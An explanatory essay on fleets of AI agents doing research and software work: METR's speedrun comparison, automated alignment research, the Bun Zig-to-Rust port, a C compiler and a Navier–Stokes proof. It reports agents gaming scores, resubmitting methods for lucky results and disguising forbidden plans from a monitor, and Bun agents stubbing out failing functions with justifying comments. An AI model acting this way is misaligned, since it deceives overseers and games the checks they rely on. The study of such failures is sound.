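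An agent can repeat this all night without supervision. Most proposals may fail, which is fine if each takes only a few minutes of computing to test. But the score must be precise enough. Two training runs of the same program rarely end with the same loss, so if the agent compares only one run with and one without a change, a change that does nothing will look like an improvement about half the time. An agent that keeps every apparent improvement will collect many useless changes. Repeating the measurement helps, but each cycle then uses more computing.

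The search can also get stuck when two changes help only in combination and each does harm alone. An agent that discards every change that makes the score worse will never find the pair. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve reduces this risk by evolving a population of programs, so a version that is not yet the best can still be used to produce new ones. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers, where the previous method needed 49. This score has no noise, because a program can check that the algorithm gives the right product and count the multiplications.

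Most research on training models falls between these cases, because a program can measure the result but the measurement is noisy and costs money. The interesting comparison is then between what agents achieve and what people would achieve for the same money.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR has made that comparison on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, as described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Since May 2024, volunteers have made 82 successive improvements, cutting the training time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to under two. That is a 33-fold speed-up, or a little over 4% per improvement on average.

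METR's measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better investment only below that budget. To estimate what human improvements cost, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and used an AI model to estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods suggested about 16 hours of work for each 1% speed-up, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time went into ideas that didn't work. METR considers the figure very uncertain.

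Six AI models then tried to improve the record from March 2026, each working independently with up to $10,000 for computing and running costs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a speed-up of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. On these estimates, even the best agent was worth using only for small budgets, because it found some improvements cheaply but stopped finding them sooner than the volunteers would have.

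This was a hard test because the agents began with a program that dozens of earlier improvements had already made very fast. An agent that starts from ordinary code would have many more improvements left to find. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original. The clearest finding is the difference between model generations, and The Decoder notes that newer models could change the results again.

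### Agents that correct faults in other models

Two groups of researchers have applied this method to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The field looks less promising for the method because much of it concerns behaviour that is hard to measure, so both groups chose parts of it that can be scored.

Wen and colleagues (2026) had agents work in parallel on the problem of training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers usually score a method by how much it closes the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. A program can compute this score because the researchers have the correct answers and withhold them from the strong model, but in that future nobody would have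 them.

In the other study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train ten known faults out of language models. The faults included deception, hallucination, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into fulfilling harmful requests). For each fault, the human researchers chose a small open model and three to five benchmarks.

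Four agents first surveyed the literature on the fault. Five more, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of them repeated the following cycle:

1. Read the survey, the shared leaderboard and its own notes, search the web, and choose a method.
2. Write a short paper that describes the method, before there are any results.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, another instance of Claude Opus 4.8, which rejects it if it breaks the rules or doesn't match the paper.
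4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a high-end graphics processor.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator and post the score and code for the other agents to see.

Every cycle began in a fresh session, and a file of notes carried over what the agent had learned. This avoids the very long contexts and repeated compaction that Kirgis and colleagues blamed for instruction drift.

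The rules prevented some easy ways to win. Agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use any benchmark's data, and they never saw the test questions. The score itself was also fairly strict. Let $s_b$ be the trained model's result on benchmark $b$, $s_b^0$ the original model's result, and 1 the best possible result. The share of the possible improvement that a method achieves on that benchmark is

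$$c_b=\frac{s_b-s_b^0}{1-s_b^0},$$

and the overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. For shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.43 and the geometric mean 0.33. If even one benchmark fails to improve, the overall score is zero. A method was also disqualified if it clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, although small losses could get through.

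The agents improved the score for all ten faults. Models trained with the best method on each leaderboard also beat the original model on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The researchers tested a selected method for each fault with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models did better than the originals in almost every case, and the gains persisted when the methods were applied to models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are good evidence that the agents changed the models' behaviour rather than simply learning to satisfy the benchmarks. The size of the change varied, and for sycophancy two runs of the full system achieved only 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

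### How the agents compared with researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The researchers implemented each idea and scored it the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

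Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents had a large advantage. The agents saw their result on each benchmark after every attempt, while the people submitted an idea once and never saw a result. An idea that greatly improved two benchmarks but left a third unchanged scored zero, and its inventor could not find this out and fix it. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general capabilities, which may reflect this lack of feedback more than a lack of good ideas.

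The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high. If all 150 methods were equally good and the scoring error had a standard deviation of two points, the top score would be about five points too high. That's a reason to trust the Petri results more than the leaderboard, since nobody chose a method by its Petri score in the main experiments.

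The agents compare better on cost. One agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents cost at most $960 for 48 hours. One person working eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200. The agents also needed about 75 hours of training on graphics processors for 150 methods, but an organisation that wants many plausible methods to examine would find this cheap. Chen and colleagues suggest that people could choose or build the benchmarks, agents could find promising methods, and people could then refine them.

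Giving the agents human ideas didn't help. The researchers started each of 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. The agents may no longer have needed guidance, as the researchers suggest. But all the runs began with the same survey of human research, and the agents could drop the human idea if something else worked better. Following the score may therefore have led both groups to similar results regardless of the idea they started with.

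The agents' ideas tended to converge. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own answers after removing the sycophantic ones. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This convergence did little visible harm here, as scores kept rising while the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly. When the researchers added a judge that rejected unoriginal proposals, the methods became more novel and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

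The study provides weaker evidence on the value of communication. When the researchers removed the shared forum, the score for sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. When they removed the literature survey, it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each result comes from a single run, and the full system's two scores, 23.3% and 29.4%, differ by about as much as the score fell without the forum.

A last experiment came closer to a company's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, on all ten faults at once. It could create training data but couldn't change the training method. After more than 50 attempts, it raised the early version's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The best data set had only about 2,400 examples, which makes the result striking.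 But the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri wasn't an independent test, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

### How agents exploit a flawed score

After the runs, Chen and colleagues used another monitor to search the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating, and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", which was an accurate description of the leaderboard. In ten cases an agent built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Some cases belonged to more than one category.

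Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repetition of a method that already worked. The safeguards seem to have been good enough for these agents. Chen and colleagues warn that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might manipulate the evaluation or select runs that make its results look good. A monitor also finds only cheating it can recognise, so 2.4% is a minimum.

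A flawed score can mislead even when the agents don't intend it to. When the researchers gave them only one benchmark to improve, the resulting method did not carry over to others. The agents did the task as set and raised the score, but their research was worthless as a remedy for the fault because one benchmark was too narrow a measure of it. Someone had to suspect this, choose several benchmarks with different sources and framings, and keep another one hidden as a check.

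### What people decide when they fix a score

Before the agents started, people had chosen ten faults worth correcting, defined each as a specific behaviour, and found and validated benchmarks for it. They had also decided how much harm to other abilities was acceptable, which shortcuts to forbid, and how long to train. In ordinary research, people often revise such decisions when a result looks odd. The finding that agents did equally well without human ideas applies only to the work that remained after these decisions.

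METR's tasks have a similar limit. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. Because a program must be able to score every task, they tend to be less open-ended and to need less judgement. They don't involve other autonomous agents, seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and rarely punish mistakes. Witkin concludes that the time horizon is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace many workers. That goes too far, since an agent that can finish a debugging task that would take a person a working day has a valuable ability. But METR itself has found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

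It is hard to say how large the drop is for real research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon for internal tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, whereas estimates based on METR's scale would suggest many hours. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustments, and the two scales measure human time differently, so the exact ratio means little. The direction of progress is clearer, as OpenAI reports that its success rate on its own two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026.

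Automating alignment research is most dangerous where no reliable score exists. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that such research includes important tasks that are both vague and hard to supervise. Agents could produce convincing work on these tasks with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent were trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues accept this point and limit their claims to faults that people can already measure.

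One option is for agents to build the scoring measures too. Chen and colleagues propose a system that turns a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a realistic test for it. In a roughly similar task in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of them useful.

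## Large software projects built by fleets

Chen and colleagues' agents could start only once people had built a score for them. Some software projects already have one, because an older program or a public set of tests defines what the new code must do. In the first half of 2026, three fleets took on large projects of this kind: a translation of an existing program, a C compiler and a web browser. The builders all worked for companies that sell AI models or coding tools, and each described a single project they had chosen themselves. Their accounts are good evidence of what fleets can do under favourable conditions, but not of how often they succeed.

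### Translating Bun from Zig to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated all 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript code, from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. People download Bun more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and it kept leaking memory or crashing because it used memory it had already released. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. For the translation, Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025.

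Sumner decided at the start that the agents would translate everything at once and that the Rust code would follow the Zig code as closely as possible, with improvements left for later. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a table. Sumner read through the guide and the table himself and tried the procedure on three of the 1,448 files.

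About 50 workflows then did the work. Each was a loop that handed out jobs from a list. The agents worked in groups of four, in which one wrote the code, two looked for reasons it was wrong, and the fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning. At the peak, 16 groups, or 64 agents, ran at once.

The list of jobs changed as the program took shape. The timings come from Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*:

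1. Translate each file (about two days).
2. Fix some 16,000 compiler errors, grouped by crate, the unit that Rust compiles separately (about 12 hours, mostly while Sumner slept).
3. Get Bun's commands to start without crashing, then fix failing tests on one machine (about two days for the tests).
4. Fix the tests that still failed on Linux, macOS and Windows (about three days).

The agents began interfering with each other's work within two minutes. They all shared one copy of the code. One agent temporarily removed all uncommitted changes, another restored them, and a third threw them away. A separate copy for every agent would have filled the disk. Sumner had the instructions changed so that agents could commit only specific files and could not run the compiler or any other slow command. He later split the fleet across four copies of the code.

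Agents also worked around errors instead of fixing them. When Sumner asked for every crate to compile, they replaced functions that contained errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify doing so. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

The main verifier was Bun's own test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so could run unchanged on both the old program and the new one. Willison (2026) considers this crucial to the project. On Linux the suite contained 60,624 tests, with almost 1.4 million individual checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Once every test passed on every platform, Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand, and merged the code. While the agents were still working, he had written that he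 would very probably throw all of it away, in a comment later copied by the Hacker News user legerdemain.

The model use before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. That excludes the time of Sumner, the project's owner, who spent most of the 11 days reading the workflows' output and changing their instructions. He guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

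### What Bun's tests missed

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why the Zig version had so many bugs if the test suite was good enough to check a million lines that nobody had reviewed. "Nobody" is a little unfair, since Sumner compared much of the Rust code with the original himself, but no person read all of it. A port can be worthwhile as long as it has fewer bugs than the program it replaces, but Kelley is right that the tests could not establish this. Developers tend to write tests for the places where the old program went wrong, and a translation can go wrong in other places.

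It did so in at least 19 places, all of which the team has fixed. In one, the Zig code added a file to a list inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig runs such a statement in every version of the program. The Rust equivalent looks almost the same but runs only in the version that developers use for testing. That version worked, but in the one that users get, the file was never added to the list and part of the development server broke. In another place, an agent used 64 as a temporary value where the original had 2,048, with a comment saying that a later phase would replace it. No later phase did, and Bun crashed on large projects.

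The tests could confirm that the Rust program behaved like the Zig program, but they were also a poor measure of whether it had fewer memory errors, which was Sumner's goal for the port. Rust lets programmers mark blocks of code as unsafe, which permits operations that the compiler can't check. A week after the merge, Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 of these blocks and estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code. It also listed functions that were labelled safe but could still cause memory errors. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) describes one that could return a reference to memory no longer in use. Anyone can repeat the count of unsafe blocks with a single search command, but the 9,300 estimate deserves less trust because AI generated the audit.

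Better evidence comes from Prisma, which was preparing a hosting service based on Bun. Prisma ran a script that made the old version leak memory. The old version passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version ran for 4,096 rounds and never used more than about 118 MiB. The Rust version also recovered from a pause that had regularly locked up the old version's database connections.

Some of the other improvements may owe little to Rust, since anyone who spends weeks going over an old codebase will find things to improve. Sumner reports a speed-up of 2% to 5% and attributes it to cross-language optimisation. Kelley replies that Zig has long supported the same optimisation, and that much of the work that shrank the program had nothing to do with the choice of language.

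A commenter in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a thread on a Zig forum, fairly points out that a traditional rewrite would have produced code that uses Rust as Rust programmers normally do, whereas this one produced Zig code in Rust syntax, and the remaining work will add to the price. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the project as serious engineering, citing the guide, the trial run and the repeated corrections to the process. Both can be right, since Sumner chose a literal translation because it was easier to check and his team would still recognise the code.

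The port is now widely used. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on it since June, and Willison found signs of the new version in his own installation. The stable release followed in August. The next release, Sumner's *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), came in early September and fixed 202 issues, not all of them caused by the port.

### A C compiler without an orchestrator

A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) reported that 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler from scratch. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The agents had no internet access, although the model had presumably seen the code of other compilers in training.

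The agents chose their own tasks. Each agent worked in its own copy of the code and claimed a task by writing a small text file with the task's name into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system rejected the second claim and that agent had to pick another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. A new session then started with an empty context, so agents had to leave notes on progress and failed approaches for later sessions.

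This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then brought in GCC, an established C compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the problem was in one of the selected files, and the agent could move some of them back to GCC to find out which. If each attempt halves the number of files left to check, finding one bad file among 4,000 takes about 12 attempts. Different agents got different selections and so found different bugs. Some failures appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and finding these required a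 further search for pairs.

Carlini turned one large task into many small ones by changing the verifier. He writes that most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He chose the project, set some of the design, collected test suites and wrote scripts to build real programs. He kept the test output short so that it would not fill the agents' context, and added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests, because agents would otherwise spend hours on them. He gave some agents standing roles, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design. When new features began to break old ones towards the end, he added stricter checks on every change. The "Almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is accurate, because Carlini kept redesigning the conditions in which the agents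 worked, even though few people intervened in their sessions.

The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, as well as large programs such as the PostgreSQL database, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It is still no substitute for GCC. Even with all its optimisations on, it produces slower code than GCC with none. Its code for an early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors was over 60 kilobytes, well above the 32-kilobyte limit, so GCC compiles that stage instead. The new compiler's own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still unreliable.

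Carlini considers the code reasonable but well below what an expert would write. He tried hard to remove several of its limitations but often broke something else. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, also reviewed the code. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner was generally impressed and concluded that design and stewardship matter more once machines do the implementation. Progress between models was fast. Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not build any large real program.

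### Cursor's web browser

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried a larger fleet on a less well-defined goal, building a web browser called FastRender from scratch. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents worked on a single project at the same time and wrote more than a million lines of code. The experiments ran for weeks and used trillions of tokens.

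The agents began as equals that coordinated through a shared file. They held each other up and avoided risks, according to Plushcap's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a summary of Lin's post. Lin's team then separated the roles. Planners and sub-planners created tasks, and workers carried them out without having to think about the whole project. Willison (2026), in a commentary also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, explains that a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished. Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases* says that a later version of the scaffold ran thousands of agents and that a single agent had been overwhelmed by the task.

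Carlini's agents managed without an orchestrator, but Cursor's needed one. The verifier may explain this difference more than the size of the fleet does. Agents can find their next task in a list of failing tests, so nobody has to plan. If there is no such list, some agent has to invent the tasks, and agents that have to choose between hard and easy problems may well choose the easy ones.

A judge agent is also a weaker check than a test suite, because it can be wrong in the same way as the agents it judges. Willison tried the browser, and Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) reproduces what he saw. Google's home page looked mostly right, but the buttons had the wrong style, a huge plus icon floated beside one of them, and the tab's name was garbled. This is impressive for a browser that agents wrote from scratch, which he had not expected until 2029, but it is far from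 ready for everyday use. In his prediction, Willison had called public conformance suites, which test whether a browser follows web standards, the "cheat code" for such a project.

| | Bun port | C compiler | Cursor's browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | 64 at the peak | 16 | hundreds, later thousands |
| Time | 11 days | two weeks | weeks |
| Model use | about $165,000 | just under $20,000 | trillions of tokens |
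| New code | about 1 million lines | 100,000 lines | over 1 million lines |
| Division of work | workflows with lists of files, errors and tests | agents claimed tasks themselves | planners gave tasks to workers |
| Final check | existing test suite, then Sumner | test suites, real programs and GCC | a judge agent |

### Why an existing program helps so much

The Bun port was easy to divide among agents, although Anthropic had thought a year earlier that most coding would not be. Agents translating different files would normally have to negotiate how the files fit together, but almost all of this was already fixed in the Zig program, so an agent could translate a file by looking at the original and the porting guide.

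The old program also makes the result checkable. If $f$ is the old program, $g$ the new one and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ the test inputs, the requirement is simply

$$g(x_i)=f(x_i)\quad\text{for every } i.$$

Each input on which the two differ is a separate job for an agent, and nobody has to decide the right answer.

Passing all 60,624 tests does not establish how often the new version of Bun goes wrong in use, because the tests are not a random sample of what users do and the agents had corrected the program until it passed them. If the tests were a random sample, a version that went wrong in a share $q$ of cases would pass all $n$ tests with probability $(1-q)^n$, which drops below 5% once $q$ exceeds about $3/n$. With 60,624 tests, this would put the error rate below one in 20,000. The true rate could be much higher in any area the tests neglect.

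Sumner's port kept the old program's architecture, the overall plan of how its parts fit together, with one large exception. The Zig code compiled as a single unit, but he wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 crates so that it would compile faster. The old code offered no guide to this split, which caused the hardest class of error in the project because crates may not depend on each other in a circle. Agents had to work out where the offending code belonged before the fleet could continue, and the 16,000 compiler errors appeared only after that.

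It is just as hard to check whether agents are working on the most important problems. In Carlini's project, agents usually picked the most obvious next problem, which was sensible as long as every failing test mattered about equally. They could not use tests to decide whether faster output was worth more than a working assembler.

Maintainability, meaning how easily people can change the code later, has no direct test either, but some failures are signs that it is poor. The compiler's new features kept breaking old ones, which suggests that its parts had become too entangled. A program can count such failures, but somebody has to decide whether to redesign the code or live with them. The same division appears in research, where the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for papers that the experts then rejected.

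Smaller projects can lack a reference program too. The CRUX team, which tests agents on long real-world tasks, had an agent build an iOS app autonomously. A program can check that an app compiles and opens, and Apple reviews every app before allowing it on the App Store. Neither check shows whether the app is useful or pleasant to use. A person can find that out by trying a small app for a few minutes, but this is hardly practical for a million lines of Rust.

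### When agents write faster than people can check

Developers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reads before merging. He et al. (July 2026) followed 802 developers whose number of pull requests doubled. Unless their colleagues also doubled their reading time, each pull request received less of it on average.

A small calculation shows how quickly this becomes a problem. Suppose a team can review $\mu$ pull requests a week and receives $\lambda$. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and random review times, the average time from proposal to decision is

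$$W=\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

weeks, as long as $\lambda$ is below $\mu$. A team that can review 25 a week and receives 20 takes one working day on average. At 24 a week, it takes a full week. At 40, the queue never stops growing, and the team must reject requests unread, hire reviewers or spend less time on each. Spending less time is the easiest of these, and the hardest for anyone outside the team to notice.

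In a fleet, the gap is far wider than a factor of two. At its peak, the Bun fleet wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Even at a generous 400 lines an hour each, it would take 195 careful readers to keep up. One person reading the whole change at that rate would need about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. That review would have cancelled most of the time the fleet saved.

Sumner therefore reviewed the process more than the code. He checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, and when he found a recurring mistake he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. This is a good way to find recurring mistakes. A person who reads a random 5% of a change has a $1-0.95^k$ chance of seeing a mistake that occurs $k$ times. That chance is 95% for a mistake that occurs 60 times, but 5% for one that occurs once, such as the temporary value of 64.

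Reviewing agents have to catch the rest. Sumner gives examples of serious bugs they found, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. But the reviewers were also Claude, and if two copies of a model share a misunderstanding, both will miss the resulting bug. The assertion that disappeared from the released version looked right in both languages, and neither of its reviewers stopped it.

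More verifiers can reduce the load on people. Since the merge, the Bun team has run a fuzzer on all of Bun's parsers. A fuzzer feeds unusual inputs to a program until it fails. When it finds a bug, Claude proposes a fix with a test that reproduces the failure, and a person reviews the proposal. After 100 billion runs, this had produced about 15 pull requests, few enough for people to read easily. But Carlini, who used to look for security holes professionally, worries about programmers who see the tests pass and release software they have never checked themselves.

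Companies often judge agent-written code by its merge rate, the share of pull requests that somebody accepts, and its revert rate, the share of merged changes that somebody later undoes. Both are easy to count but can mislead. A high merge rate may mean that the code is good, that agents got the easy tasks, or that tired reviewers approve whatever passes the tests. The revert rate covers only faults that somebody notices and chooses to fix by removing the whole change. By these measures, the Bun port is one pull request, merged and never reverted. Its 19 regressions don't appear, because the team repaired each of them with another change. Code that works but is hard to build on doesn't appear either. If a team stopped reading its pull requests, its merge rate would rise at once, but the faults it let in might take months to appear.

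## Mathematical proofs found by fleets

A test suite like Bun's can miss mistakes, but mathematical proofs can be checked more strictly. Lean, a programming language for proofs, rejects a proof unless every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a theorem whose proof passes holds in every case.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. Nearly everything outsiders know about the run comes from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), though anyone can check the proof.

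### What the agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid. For a fluid of constant density, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=-\nabla p+\nu\,\Delta u+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0,$$

where $u$ is the velocity at each point, $p$ the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and $f$ any external force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time. Mathematicians call this a blow-up or a singularity. Real fluids can't do it, because they consist of molecules, whereas the equations treat a fluid as continuous. A blow-up would therefore be a failure of the equations as a description of the fluid.

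The official description of the problem, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton, contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution. Under A and B, a fluid with no external force stays smooth for ever, in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). Under C and D, smoothness can break down in the same two settings, and a smooth external force is allowed.

OpenAI's agents proved C and D. In their example, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches, and its core shrinks as it speeds up. The speed grows without limit, but the total energy stays finite.

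The force matters because a blow-up with an arbitrary force is trivial. Take any velocity that grows to infinity, and rearrange the equation to find the force that would produce it:

$$f=\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u+\nabla p-\nu\,\Delta u.$$

Normally this force grows to infinity too, so the fluid reaches infinite speed only because something pushes it infinitely hard. The force stays smooth only if the terms on the right cancel almost exactly while each becomes enormous, and the difficulty was finding a motion for which they do.

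C also doesn't contradict A, because a fluid could stay smooth when left alone and still blow up under a carefully chosen force. Most experts write the problem without the force, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, and some may feel that OpenAI found a loophole. OpenAI answered the prize question as worded, but in September nobody had shown that a viscous fluid can blow up without a force.

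Much of the groundwork came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years on blow-ups with a force. They build a solution in layers, each a small correction that varies more rapidly in space than the last. In a post about their method, the mathematician Terence Tao explains that the slowly varying layers amplify the rapidly varying ones until the rapid ones dominate just before the blow-up (Tao, 2026). Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the sum of infinitely many smooth forces can be rough. By 2023 they had a blow-up with a rough force for a version of the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI relied heavily on their work, and quotes Fefferman calling them the heroes of the story.

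### How the run went

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they decided to try the model on all the open ones. There were six, including the Riemann hypothesis, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said they hadn't expected it to solve any.

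The agents worked in groups of different sizes and could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably contained Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. The researchers gave statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others. This was sensible because nobody knew which side was true, and a group that must also guess the answer can spend much of its time on the wrong one.

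The researchers also set some easier problems, including blow-up for the Euler equations. Nearly 100 agents worked on this for about 50 hours and found a blow-up with no external force. The result surprised OpenAI and led the researchers to move agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, with the Euler solution in their prompts. They switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available.

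They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group, then gave them to other groups. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared their role to that of a bumble bee "cross-pollinating across different groups". The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

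The agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first of them started. If the Euler agents started at the same time as the others, the concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes lasted less than two days. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the new one, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

The table shows who made the main decisions. Where OpenAI is vague, it gives the most natural reading.

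| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which problems to attempt | People, after hearing a rumour |
| What would count as a solution | People: Fefferman's description for the Clay Institute |
| Which statement each group should try to prove | People |
| Whether to try the easier Euler problem | People |
| How to attack a problem | Agents, though people asked for variety and passed on ideas |
| How to divide the work within a group | Agents, apparently |
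| When to move agents to Navier–Stokes | People, after the agents' Euler result |
| Which insights to pass between groups | People, with Codex preparing the summaries |
| How to express the proof in Lean | GPT-6 Astra |
| Whether to accept and publish the result | People, relying on Lean |

The agents did the mathematics, and people acted much like research managers who can't do the mathematics themselves but can see which group is making progress. The people's most valuable decision may have been to move agents after the Euler result. Nobody gave the agents that choice, so it's unclear whether they would have moved on their own.

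While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens. This is an average of 270 messages and 13 million tokens for each of 10,000 agents. They produced about 48,000 tokens per message, so they probably used far more tokens for their own reasoning than for messaging each other.

This evidence doesn't establish whether the problem needed 10,000 agents or whether the larger fleet only saved time. The number of agents, the model and the prompts all changed during the run, and OpenAI reports no comparison with a smaller group on the same budget. The Euler result suggests that 100 agents could already do a lot.

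### What it cost

The published cost figures differ mainly because they cover different things. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI executives told journalists that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars".

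The highest figure is $15 million, from Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. He multiplied the 300 billion output tokens that the agents produced on all the problems by the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, which fits Bubeck's estimate quite well. But the agents ran on a different model whose running cost only OpenAI knows, and none of these figures seems to include the cost of training it.

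### The dispute over credit

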